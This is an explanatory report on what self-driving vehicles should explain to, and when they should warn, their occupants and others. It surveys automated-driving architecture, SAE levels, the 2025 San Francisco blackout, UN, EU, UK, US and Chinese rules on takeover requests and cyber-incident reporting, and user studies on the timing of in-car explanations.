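# What self-driving vehicles should explain, and when they should warn the people in them

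## The vehicle, the people it must inform, and the terms used

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on, including steering, braking, accelerating and signaling. The occupants (anyone inside the vehicle) do not make its driving decisions and often cannot see the reasons for them. Researchers and regulators therefore ask for explanations of what the vehicle does and for alerts when something needs a person's attention, including an attack on the vehicle's software, networks or sensors.

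Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out. The taxi stops at the line and waits while a cyclist, still some way off, approaches from the right. The passenger thinks a human driver would already have gone and wonders why the taxi has not.

The software may be giving way to the cyclist, or it may be waiting for an answer from remote staff (people outside the vehicle who advise it, talk to its passengers or send help). A sensor may have failed, or an attacker may have corrupted the data the vehicle relies on. These situations all look the same from the back seat, but they call for different messages, and perhaps for different behaviour from the passenger.

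San Francisco saw many such stops on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a power substation put traffic lights out across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of robotaxis from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, halting with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the junction, where other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which each vehicle halts and then takes its turn, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software also occasionally requests a confirmation check, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, a cause passengers would hardly have guessed. InsideEVs reported that human operators had to review each request and that cars froze while they waited for an answer.

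So a passenger in one of those waiting cars who thought "the lights are out, that's why" would have had a true fact and a plausible reason, and would still have missed what was holding the car. A faithful explanation names the factors that in fact produced the decision. Here it would have been something like "waiting for a reply from support staff". (This rests on Waymo's word. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and some cars may simply have lost contact.)

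### From sensors to motion

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of an ADS into perception, localisation, planning and control. Engineers often add prediction as a stage between perception and planning. At the dark junction, the stages run roughly as follows.

Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene that might include unlit traffic lights and a cyclist on the right. Localisation works out where the taxi is, typically from satellite navigation and a map. Prediction estimates where everything that moves will be over the next few seconds. If the cyclist is 30 metres from the point where the two paths cross and rides at 5 metres per second, she gets there in six seconds. If the taxi needs five seconds to clear that point,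 the gap between them is one second. Planning compares the possible actions, and if the engineers require a gap of three seconds, the plan is to wait. Control then turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects for any difference between the planned and actual motion.

If engineers had written every step as a rule, they could explain why the taxi waited by pointing to the three-second rule, but much of a modern ADS is learned instead. Training a neural network adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples, and no single value stands for "cyclist" or "give way". Dividing the software into stages still helps, because if perception passes a list of objects to prediction, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on the list and what speed the software estimated for her. It is much harder to say why the network classified that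 patch of pixels as a cyclist. The reason for a decision can also lie several stages earlier, since a planner may have chosen correctly given a bad forecast. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey led from the University of Oxford, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) complained that most work on explainable AI deals with a single network or even single neurons, while a vehicle is a set of interacting subsystems.

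End-to-end systems lack even the intermediate list, because one model performs the entire task from perception to decision. Unless its developers build in some readable output, engineers have nothing to inspect between the camera image and the decision. Japan raised this in an October 2026 paper to the UN group that drafts rules for automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes such papers, Japan credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and depending less on detailed maps. It worries that people have limited insight into how the model reaches a decision, that decisions are difficult to reproduce, and that accident investigators will struggle to find a root cause. The paper proposes a way to work through these issues but contains no requirements yet.

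### Fallback users and passengers

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels of automation. At Level 0 a person drives. At Level 1 the vehicle assists with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the person is still driving and has to watch the road. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS). *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, distinguishes these levels by what the person may have to do. At Level 3 the person must drive if prompted, to maintain safety. At Level 4 the person may need to drive to reach the destination, but not to maintain safety, and some Level 4 vehicles cannot be driven by a person. A Level 5 vehicle can drive itself anywhere.

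Level 3 and 4 systems work only inside an operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. One system might be designed for motorway traffic jams, and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather.

A fallback user is a person who must take over driving when the system signals them to, and that signal is called a takeover request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a Level 3 system for slow traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the system alerts the fallback user in time for them to resume driving. A passenger has no duty to drive and often no means of doing so. Under SAE's list of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 4 passenger does not have to work out how the vehicle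 should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, usually stopped state the vehicle brings itself to when it cannot continue.

The new UN rules make the same division without the level numbers. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page from a vehicle-security vendor, they distinguish features that require a fallback user from features that do not. If a fallback user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to what the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition". (One of these texts, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object.)

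A person's role matters more than the SAE level in specifying an alert, because the levels describe the feature in use at a given moment. The same person in the same car can be a driver, a fallback user and a passenger within one trip. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is also blurred. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision of the standard allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people inside the vehicle at Level 4.

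An alert's usefulness depends on what its recipient is able to do. A takeover request can lead to a competent human driving the car if it comes early enough and the person is fit to respond. SAE International defines a role by what the design expects of someone, regardless of what that person actually does, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. Similarly, a fallback user may be asleep and still hold that role, which is a reason to plan for takeover requests that nobody answers.

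No alert can get that result from the passenger in the taxi. She can stay in her seat, call remote staff or perhaps press a button to request that the taxi pull over. She can also open the door and get out, which may be the most dangerous thing anyone there could do with a cyclist coming up to the junction. A frightening message with no instruction might well make her more likely to get out.

A self-driving vehicle can stop without being in a minimal risk condition. A taxi that waits at the line for a cyclist is still driving, because waiting is part of the driving task. If the same taxi abandons the trip and parks at the kerb, it has reached a minimal risk condition. It is less clear whether a car that abandons its trip in the middle of a junction has reached one. A British paper of September 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the definition of a minimal risk condition among the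 questions still open, along with what the vehicle must do after the stop.

### Who receives the information

Fallback users and passengers are only two of the recipients. The table shows what each recipient could do at the dark junction and what information would help.

| Recipient | What they can do | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback user | Resume driving | A takeover request in good time, and where to look |
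| Passenger | Wait, contact remote staff, ask for a stop, get out | Why the taxi has stopped, and whether to stay inside |
| Remote staff | Advise the ADS, talk to the passenger, send help | The camera view, and the exact question that needs an answer |
| Other road users | Give way, go first, keep clear | Whether the taxi is about to move |
| Emergency services | Direct traffic, reach the occupants, clear the road | Whether the taxi could move by itself, who is inside, whom to call |
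| Investigators | Establish the cause, press for changes | A timed record of what the sensors, software and controls did |
| The vehicle's own control software | Slow down, disregard a suspect sensor, stop | A machine-readable signal that some data are not trustworthy |

The last row lists software because, under a cyber attack, it is often the only recipient that can act in time, even though it does not need a reason in words. Intrusion detection, which monitors a vehicle's networks, software and sensor data for signs of attack, is of little use if its result appears only on a screen in front of somebody who cannot drive.

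Remote staff are usually defined too loosely. Another British paper in the UN group, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts remote support into four kinds. In remote assistance, staff supply information while the ADS goes on driving. In remote fleet management, they observe. Remote termination disables the automated features until someone lifts the block. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs the driving task, which SAE does not regard as automated driving, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). Waymo's confirmation checks appear to be remote assistance. Remote assistance can fail for many vehicles at once, as it did in San Francisco, and passenger messages that depend on a human voice may then fail too.

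People outside the vehicle get much less information. Japan has proposed a marker lamp to show that an ADS is driving, and cites surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany in which about 70% of respondents supported making this visible from outside. The cyclist could learn from such a lamp that an ADS is driving the taxi, but not whether the taxi is waiting for her. Emergency services so far seem to learn about the vehicles mainly through training, and Waymo reports that more than 25,000 first responders have been trained to deal with its cars. Investigators depend on what the vehicle has stored, and UN News (2026) reported that the UN rules require a system that records safety-relevant data for oversight.

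Researchers have often not specified who an explanation is for. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, found that only 67 of 135 papers did. It is hard to judge whether the explanations in the other 68 were good enough, because a heat map over a camera image may be just what a developer wants but mean nothing to a passenger.

### Explanations, alerts and timing

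An explanation states why the vehicle did, is doing or will do something. An alert signals that something needs attention or action, whether or not it gives a reason. "Take over now" is an alert, "Giving way to a cyclist" is an explanation, and "Take over now, heavy rain ahead" is both. One can succeed where the other fails. A chime may get the fallback user's hands onto the wheel but leave him with no idea what to look for, and a passenger may get an accurate explanation of sensor disagreement and still not know whether to stay in the car.

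Omeiza and colleagues sort the questions people ask a vehicle into four types, all of which apply at the junction. "What are you doing?" is about the vehicle's status, so "Stopped at junction" answers it without giving a cause. "Why did you stop?" is about the factors behind the action. "Why didn't you go before the cyclist?" compares the action with one the passenger expected, and is probably closest to what she has in mind. "What would you do if the lights came back on?" is about a case that has not happened.

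Timing limits what an answer can contain. Before the action, the taxi can announce that the lights ahead are out and that it will stop, so the stop doesn't surprise the passenger, but the plan may change if the lights come back. During the action, there is time for only a few words, and the reason may change from the cyclist to the unanswered request while she reads them. Afterwards, a trip record on her phone or an investigator's report can give as much detail as anyone wants, but the explanation can no longer affect what she does at the junction, and it can only be as good as the data the vehicle kept.

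### How explainability came to be asked of vehicles

The Oxford survey is a fair record of how the subject looked in 2021. Omeiza and colleagues gave accountability and trust as the main reasons for wanting explanations. They illustrated accountability with the "Molly problem", a case from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. Only the vehicle's account of what it observed, and of the rules and signs it acted on, could help to establish the cause. Omeiza and colleagues also wanted people's trust to match what the vehicle can do, and counted both too much and too little trust as failures.

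They also appealed to the "right to explanation" that many read into the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. This looks like their weakest ground. They argue that vehicles can collect personal data, such as a passenger's frequent routes, but that does little to establish a right to know why the taxi braked.

Two gaps in the survey matter for the taxi at the junction. Its list of recipients includes passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, developers, technicians, regulators, investigators and insurers, but not remote staff or emergency services, although much depended on both groups in San Francisco four years later. The survey also found standards for vehicle safety but none for explainability in autonomous driving. One of the safety standards it lists, UL 4600, is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The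 taxi's safety case might have to include evidence that the message on the passenger's screen does not lead people to step out in front of cyclists.

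## Establishing what laws and standards already require

In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues found no standard for explainability in autonomous driving. Regulators have written a great deal since, but they mostly require a vehicle to communicate its status: whether the system is on, has failed, or needs somebody to take the wheel. A duty to explain a driving decision is much harder to find.

### The UN rules of June 2026

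On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted on two sets of rules that an AFP report in The Korea Herald described as identical. It needed two votes because countries belong to two different agreements. The first vote, under the 1958 Agreement, produced draft UN Regulation No. 185. Under that agreement, a manufacturer whose vehicle passes in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China are outside it and voted under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. That vote produced Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

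Neither text bound a manufacturer in October 2026. The objection period for Regulation 185 ends on 30 January 2027, and the United Nations notification provides for entry into force on the date of adoption. AFP counted 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement, which means that 13 would have to object. More than half of the 62 voted in June, all of them in favour, so a blocking minority looks unlikely. (In UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, entry into force was "roughly one month" away. That cannot be right for Regulation 185, given the notification.)

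The global text has more steps left. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, describes them. After the vote establishes the regulation, each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so notifies the UN in writing. Regulation 26 places no duty on carmakers in a country until that country has finished this process.

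According to GlobalAutoRegs, the adopted Regulation 185 consists of document WP.29/2026/137 and the changes in WP.29-199-07, which affected the fallback requirements, so a specifier needs both. The equivalent global document is WP.29/2026/139. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group remarked, in session reports included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the regulation and its global equivalent rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers therefore probably have to argue that their messages to occupants work, because there is no fixed list of words and sounds to copy.

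The provisions on users are in paragraph 6.2.2 of Regulation 185 and paragraph 4.2.2 of the global text. They describe a handover as a "deactivation procedure", which either the ADS or the user can start. As well as signalling to the user, the ADS has to assess whether the fallback user is available and "suitably engaged", which in the adopted wording involves contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving.

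Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, already want to change this part. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the papers they submitted in early October 2026. Under their proposals, a fallback user watching a film as the car neared the end of its motorway stretch could first get an advance notice, which would not start the handover procedure. Once the procedure started, the car would stop the film and signal to him in more than one way, such as sound and vibration, until the handover succeeded or failed. The warnings would escalate if he was slow to re-engage. As he took the wheel, the ADS would gradually reduce its own control, and it could take full control back if the car was not being driven safely. If he ran out of time, the ADS would end the procedure and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition.

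The ADS would also have to tell him promptly that the procedure had ended, and why. This is the closest the UN papers come to requiring an explanation for a person in the vehicle. The duty is narrow, since "Handover cancelled, eyes not on the road" would presumably satisfy it and the ADS would not have to say why it had asked him to drive. Five sponsors thought the duty worth proposing, so Regulation 185 presumably enters into force without it.

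Other parts of the text that affect message design are also unfinished. British papers in the same batch list requirements that have no matching assessment provision, and note in particular that it is unclear how the user information requirements would be assessed. A manufacturer could nominally meet such a requirement, and two approval authorities could reasonably disagree about what evidence it must provide. The British list also notes that nothing governs reactivation after a fault has cleared. If a taxi stops for a sensor fault that then disappears, the regulation gives the designer no guidance on what to tell the passenger before the taxi moves again.

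The rules for remote staff are less clear. GlobalAutoRegs counts 19 references to remote functions in Regulation 185, of which only remote termination is defined. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were meant to have the same meaning, and that both cover support with tactical decisions while the ADS keeps driving. But the drafters decided to give no guidance on the entry for reporting that a vehicle needed such help to get through a situation (GlobalAutoRegs). Two of the October papers address problems closer to what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout. The UK may propose requirements for how an ADS behaves when expected remote support does not arrive, and the European Commission wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

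Japan surveyed governments and industry about end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that respondents generally found the Regulation 185 framework applicable to these systems and did not want to treat them as a special case, but considered explainability and root-cause analysis important. Japan proposes to develop explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting them, which would mainly help engineers and investigators.

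The drafting group is due to hold the first meeting of its next phase in The Hague in December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. A vehicle designed now will probably be subject to two or three versions of the user provisions while it is on the road, and the October proposals are a fair guide to how those provisions will change.

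### Regulation 157 and the ten-second minimum

For a car with a fallback user, the binding UN text is the older and much more specific *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver.

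Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The request must include a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration. It must escalate within four seconds and then include a vibration unless the car is standing still. If the fallback user does not respond, the system waits until at least ten seconds after the request began before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, which slows the car to a stop. In ten seconds, a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h, the limit in the original version, and about 361 metres at the 130 km/h that later amendments allow.

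After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it may start to stop itself. This minimum is not a measure of how long a person needs to respond. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, the car may start stopping immediately. For an event the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if nobody responds.

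The regulation also requires the driver to be shown whether the system is on, any failure that affects it, and when a minimum risk manoeuvre or an emergency manoeuvre is under way. The instruction to take over must include a picture of hands and a steering control, but explanatory text is optional. A manufacturer may therefore display "roadworks ahead" or just "take over", although the two messages would lead a fallback user to look for quite different things on the road.

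Several of the October proposals would bring Regulation 185 up to the level of Regulation 157, which already requires escalating signals and makes the car suspend on-screen entertainment when it asks the driver to take over. Anyone specifying a new system with a fallback user could reasonably adopt those parts of Regulation 157 now.

### Fully automated vehicles in the EU

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with someone in the driving seat, so it has no provisions for passengers in driverless taxis. The EU has had rules for such vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, added a separate annex for automated valet parking, but every type-approval under the regulation still has to meet the technical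 specifications in Annex II. Slides from DG GROW, the Commission's industry department, had set out the plan in 2024 to approve vehicles in small series first and then move to unlimited series, starting with parking.

Annex II contains the fullest set of duties towards passengers of any vehicle rules discussed here. The system must give occupants adequate information where safe operation requires it, and must inform them about safety hazards. It must signal failures and the resulting operating state to the occupants and any remote operator. When it is going to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, it must signal this to occupants and other road users, for example with hazard lights. Occupants must have a way to request a stop.

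If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must be able to call that operator from inside the vehicle. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles leave a minimal risk condition, points out that the vehicle must also provide cameras that let the operator assess the cabin and the surroundings. DGITM (2024), a French transport ministry document, quotes the regulation's definition of the remote operator as someone who may carry out an on-board operator's tasks remotely where that is safe, but must not drive the vehicle.

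The passenger in the taxi at the dark junction is entitled to a signal if a sensor has failed or if the taxi abandons the trip and pulls over. If the taxi is waiting for the cyclist or for an answer from remote staff, neither duty applies, because nothing has failed and the taxi has not abandoned the trip. The general duty to inform her where safe operation requires it might apply if she seems likely to get out, but that would take some argument, and "please stay seated" would satisfy it without any mention of the cyclist. The regulation's specific duties cover failures and abandoned trips, but passengers are at least as likely to be puzzled by a vehicle that is working as designed.

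### Who must hear about a cyber attack

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, is the main binding text on vehicle cyber security, and it does not oblige anyone to tell occupants about an attack. Manufacturers must run a cyber security management system, a set of processes for finding and managing risks over the life of a vehicle type. Their vehicles must have measures to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and keep data for later analysis. Manufacturers must report the results of their monitoring to the approval authority or its technical service at least once a year, and more often if relevant.

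The companion text on software updates, UN Regulation 156, does cover what users are told. Before an update, the manufacturer must be able to tell the vehicle user its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it succeeded. An owner could therefore learn that her car has received a security fix even though no one was required to tell her about the attack that made it necessary.

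The new UN rules add reporting requirements for manufacturers but, as far as the published papers show, no requirement to warn occupants. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that commented on the draft global text, describes three layers of reporting: timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. A draft guidance paper would clarify which cyber incidents are reportable. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the earlier wording covered a compromised "safety-relevant ECU" (an electronic control unit, a small computer that runs functions such as braking). The new wording would cover any identified cyber security threat to such a unit. That lowers the threshold considerably, because a threat can exist without a successful attack. Where Regulation 155 applies, the reporting has to align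 with it. The guidance would help people interpret the rules but create no obligations of its own.

General EU law goes somewhat further than vehicle law here. The NIS 2 Directive (2022), on the security of important networks and services, covers motor vehicle manufacturers above a certain size. It requires them to send the national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Where applicable, they must also tell service recipients who may be affected by a significant threat what they can do about it. A passenger might count as a recipient if the manufacturer also runs the taxi service. Companies must do this "without undue delay", but a notice that is fast by company standards may still come far too late for someone in a moving car.

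The GDPR requires a company to inform people directly when a breach of their personal data is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. Passengers could be entitled to notice if an attacker copied the cabin recordings from a fleet of taxis, but the duty might not apply if the attacker interfered with the brakes and took no data.

The EU's rule that occupants must be informed of safety hazards seems to be the strongest basis in current vehicle law for a duty to alert passengers during an attack. An attack that makes the ride unsafe is a hazard on any ordinary reading, and the rule makes no exception for hazards caused deliberately. But this duty is an inference from general wording, and the rule only requires information about the hazard ("the vehicle is stopping, stay seated"), so a manufacturer could comply without mentioning an attacker.

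### The UK, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives takeover requests a legal effect they lack in the UN texts. While an authorised feature is driving, the fallback user, whom the Act calls a "user-in-charge", is largely immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. That immunity ends once the car has issued a takeover request, or "transition demand", and the period for responding has passed. Whether the person could perceive the alert and had enough time to prepare may therefore decide whether they committed an offence, and the Act deals with both through authorisation. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators, who must deal with problems that arise during a journey.

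Much of the practical detail of the British rules is still missing. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a law firm's briefing of 7 July (Gardner, 2026), lists secondary legislation, guidance and procedures for authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring among the items still to be developed. Gardner expects international standards to play a central role in the technical requirements, so British rules on alerts may resemble Regulation 185 and share its gaps.

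The United States has no federal rule on what a self-driving vehicle must tell its occupants. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes to the agency. Consumer Reports wants companies to also report whether the system had asked a person to intervene, whether it had begun moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff were involved. Anyone measuring how often takeover requests go unanswered would need this information. NHTSA has prioritized reducing the reporting burden. Its request to reinstate the reporting for three years describes modifications that "streamlined" the requirements and sharpened their focus on safety-critical information.

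NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026, and comments are due to close a year later. Possible chapters include the human-machine interface, accessible design, remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders. These would cover most of the recipients at the dark junction, but the guidance is not binding.

California goes further than the federal government. Its Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle with an operator to have a visible indicator in the cabin that shows when the technology is engaged, and to alert the operator if it detects a failure of that technology. For driverless vehicles, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a communication link that lets remote staff and passengers talk to each other if a failure endangers the passengers or other road users. A state law that took effect in July 2026 adds a voice link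 that lets emergency responders beside a driverless vehicle reach a human. The operator alert and the passenger link are both meant for failures, and a taxi held up by a backlog of confirmation checks has not clearly failed.

China has moved fastest in turning the UN draft into a binding national standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 was published on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types with Level 3 or 4 systems from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and aims to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane when a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. What the car should tell people depends on where it stops, because "stay inside" and "leave by the right-hand door" suit different places. At the UN,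 China's representative said the regulation was based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, covers vehicle cyber security.

### The AI Act and the right to an explanation

Two EU statutes do little to help the passenger at the junction, though people who believe the law already entitles passengers to explanations are usually thinking of one of them.

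The AI Act (2024) mostly leaves road vehicles to type-approval law. When AI is a safety component of a vehicle, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to the manufacturer. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, including rules under the same parent law as Regulation 2022/1426. The requirements include record-keeping, human oversight and information that lets the organisation using a system interpret its output, so they may eventually reach vehicles through those rules. Article 86 of the Act creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it applies to a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list includes safety components in the management of road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that category.

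The GDPR gives people rights over fully automated decisions that use their personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to such decisions can obtain an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This comes close to legally requiring a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of how such systems generally work would not be enough.

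But the demand applies only to a certain kind of decision. If a taxi company's software banned a passenger because of her trip history, she would have a good case. When the taxi brakes for a cyclist, it is processing data about the road scene, and it would have braked for any passenger. A collision would certainly affect her significantly, so a lawyer might argue that the decision whether to brake falls within the rule, but that decision was hardly made about her on the basis of her data. She can more safely rely on her right to a copy of the personal data the company holds, such as the route, the times and any cabin recording. With luck, these would show when the taxi stopped and for how long, but she would have to guess why.

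### The duties side by side

The table sets out the main duties as they stood in October 2026. None requires anyone to tell an occupant why the vehicle chose one driving action over another. Only one row mentions a reason, and it is a proposal that concerns a failed handover.

| Duty | Recipient | Trigger | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover request, escalating within 4 seconds | Fallback user | System reaches its limits or fails | UN Regulation 157 | In force |
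| Show system status, failures and manoeuvres to stop | Fallback user | System on, failure, or manoeuvre under way | UN Regulation 157 | In force |
| Assess availability and engagement at handover | The ADS itself | Deactivation procedure | UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | 185: objections possible until 30 January 2027; 26: awaits national adoption |
| State that a handover has ended, and why | User | Handover ends without success | Amendment to both texts | Proposed October 2026 |
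| Inform about safety hazards; signal failures | Occupants; remote operator for failures | Hazard or failure | EU 2022/1426 | In force |
| Signal the intention to stop | Occupants, other road users | Move to a minimal risk condition | EU 2022/1426 | In force |
| Provide a call link and camera views | Passengers (link), remote operator (views) | Remote staff are part of the safety concept | EU 2022/1426 | In force |
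| Report results of attack monitoring | Approval authority or technical service | At least yearly | UN Regulation 155 | In force |
| Report threats to safety-relevant control units | Authorities | Threat identified | Guidance on Regulations 185 and 26 | Draft, not binding |
| Explain a software update's purpose and effects | Vehicle user | Before the update | UN Regulation 156 | In force |
| Early warning of a cyber incident | National authorities | Significant incident | NIS 2 Directive | In force through national laws |
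| Notify a personal data breach | People affected | High risk to their rights | GDPR | In force |
| Transition demand with time to prepare | User-in-charge | Feature needs a human driver | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted; detailed rules to come |
| Report certain crashes | NHTSA | Crash | US Standing General Order | Reinstatement with changes requested in 2026 |
| Alert to a technology failure | Operator in the vehicle | Failure detected | California Vehicle Code | In force |
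| Two-way voice contact | Passengers, remote staff | Failure that endangers people | California motor vehicle rules | In force |
| Stop safely if nobody takes over | The ADS itself | Fallback user fails to take over | China GB 44721:2026 | New types from 1 July 2027 |

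## Deciding when to explain, to whom, and what to say

No rule in force requires the taxi at the dark junction to tell its passenger why it is waiting, so whoever specifies its messages must decide whether to explain. They must also decide who receives the explanation, whether it comes before or after the action, what it contains, how long it is, and whether it is delivered as speech, sound, light, text or vibration. User studies provide evidence on all of these choices, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. The studies from 2014 to 2020 used simulators or videos, at a time when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless taxi. Work from 2025 and 2026 also covers real robotaxi riders, blind passengers and cars that speak without being asked.

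### Which events need an explanation

Passengers do not want an explanation for everything, and they disagree about what needs one. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people, most of them students, to watch 38 short driving clips as if they were passengers and to rate from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. The average ran from 2.27 for one clip to 8.22 for another. People tended to agree that near-crashes needed explaining but not about ordinary driving, and opinions on a single clip typically varied a lot (a standard deviation of 2.97). With 18 raters, that leaves each average uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so the study separates the top of the list from the bottom but cannot rank the clips in between. Aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower on average than cautious ones. (Anyone who usually drove above 35 mph where the limit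 was 30 counted as aggressive, so the label takes in plenty of ordinary motorists.)

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested what happens when a car speaks less. In virtual reality, 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers under two policies. Under one, the car spoke at the start of every event. Under the other, it spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or stayed silent, as the researchers had decided in advance. The selective policy cut perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale and raised ratings for appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09. Trust was almost the same under both policies (4.95 and 4.96), but usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. The table gives the ratings for each event, with the rating for the always-speak policy first in each pair.

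| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriateness | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Speak at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
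| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Speak 20 seconds later | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Speak 20 seconds later | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Riders rated silence low on usefulness, but they could hardly call a message that never came useful, so appropriateness is probably the better measure. On appropriateness, silence made no clear difference for the pedestrian and the work zone, which riders could see for themselves. It helped with the mild slowdown, which hardly mattered to someone watching a video. Delaying the message helped both times. Small differences in the ratings may not mean much, because riders found the emergency vehicle message slightly more interrupting under the selective policy even though the message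 and its timing were the same under both policies. Each row also pairs one event with one activity, so the ratings can't show whether riders welcomed silence because of the video or because of the slowdown.

Silence also has a drawback that the averages don't show. One rider wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Riders who already trusted automated vehicles liked the selective policy much better than those who didn't (the correlation between trust and the policy's advantage in appropriateness was 0.79, very high for data of this kind). So the people who trust the car least seem to want the most confirmation, and a single fixed policy will suit one group better than the other. The obvious answer seems to be a setting for how much the car speaks, starting fairly high for first-time riders.

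A workable rule is to explain an event if the passenger has to act on it, or if it would surprise her and she can't see the cause. Everything else can wait until she asks. The taxi at the junction meets the second condition. The passenger can see that the lights are out, but she wouldn't think a distant cyclist was a reason to stay put, and she can't see that the taxi's request to remote staff has gone unanswered.

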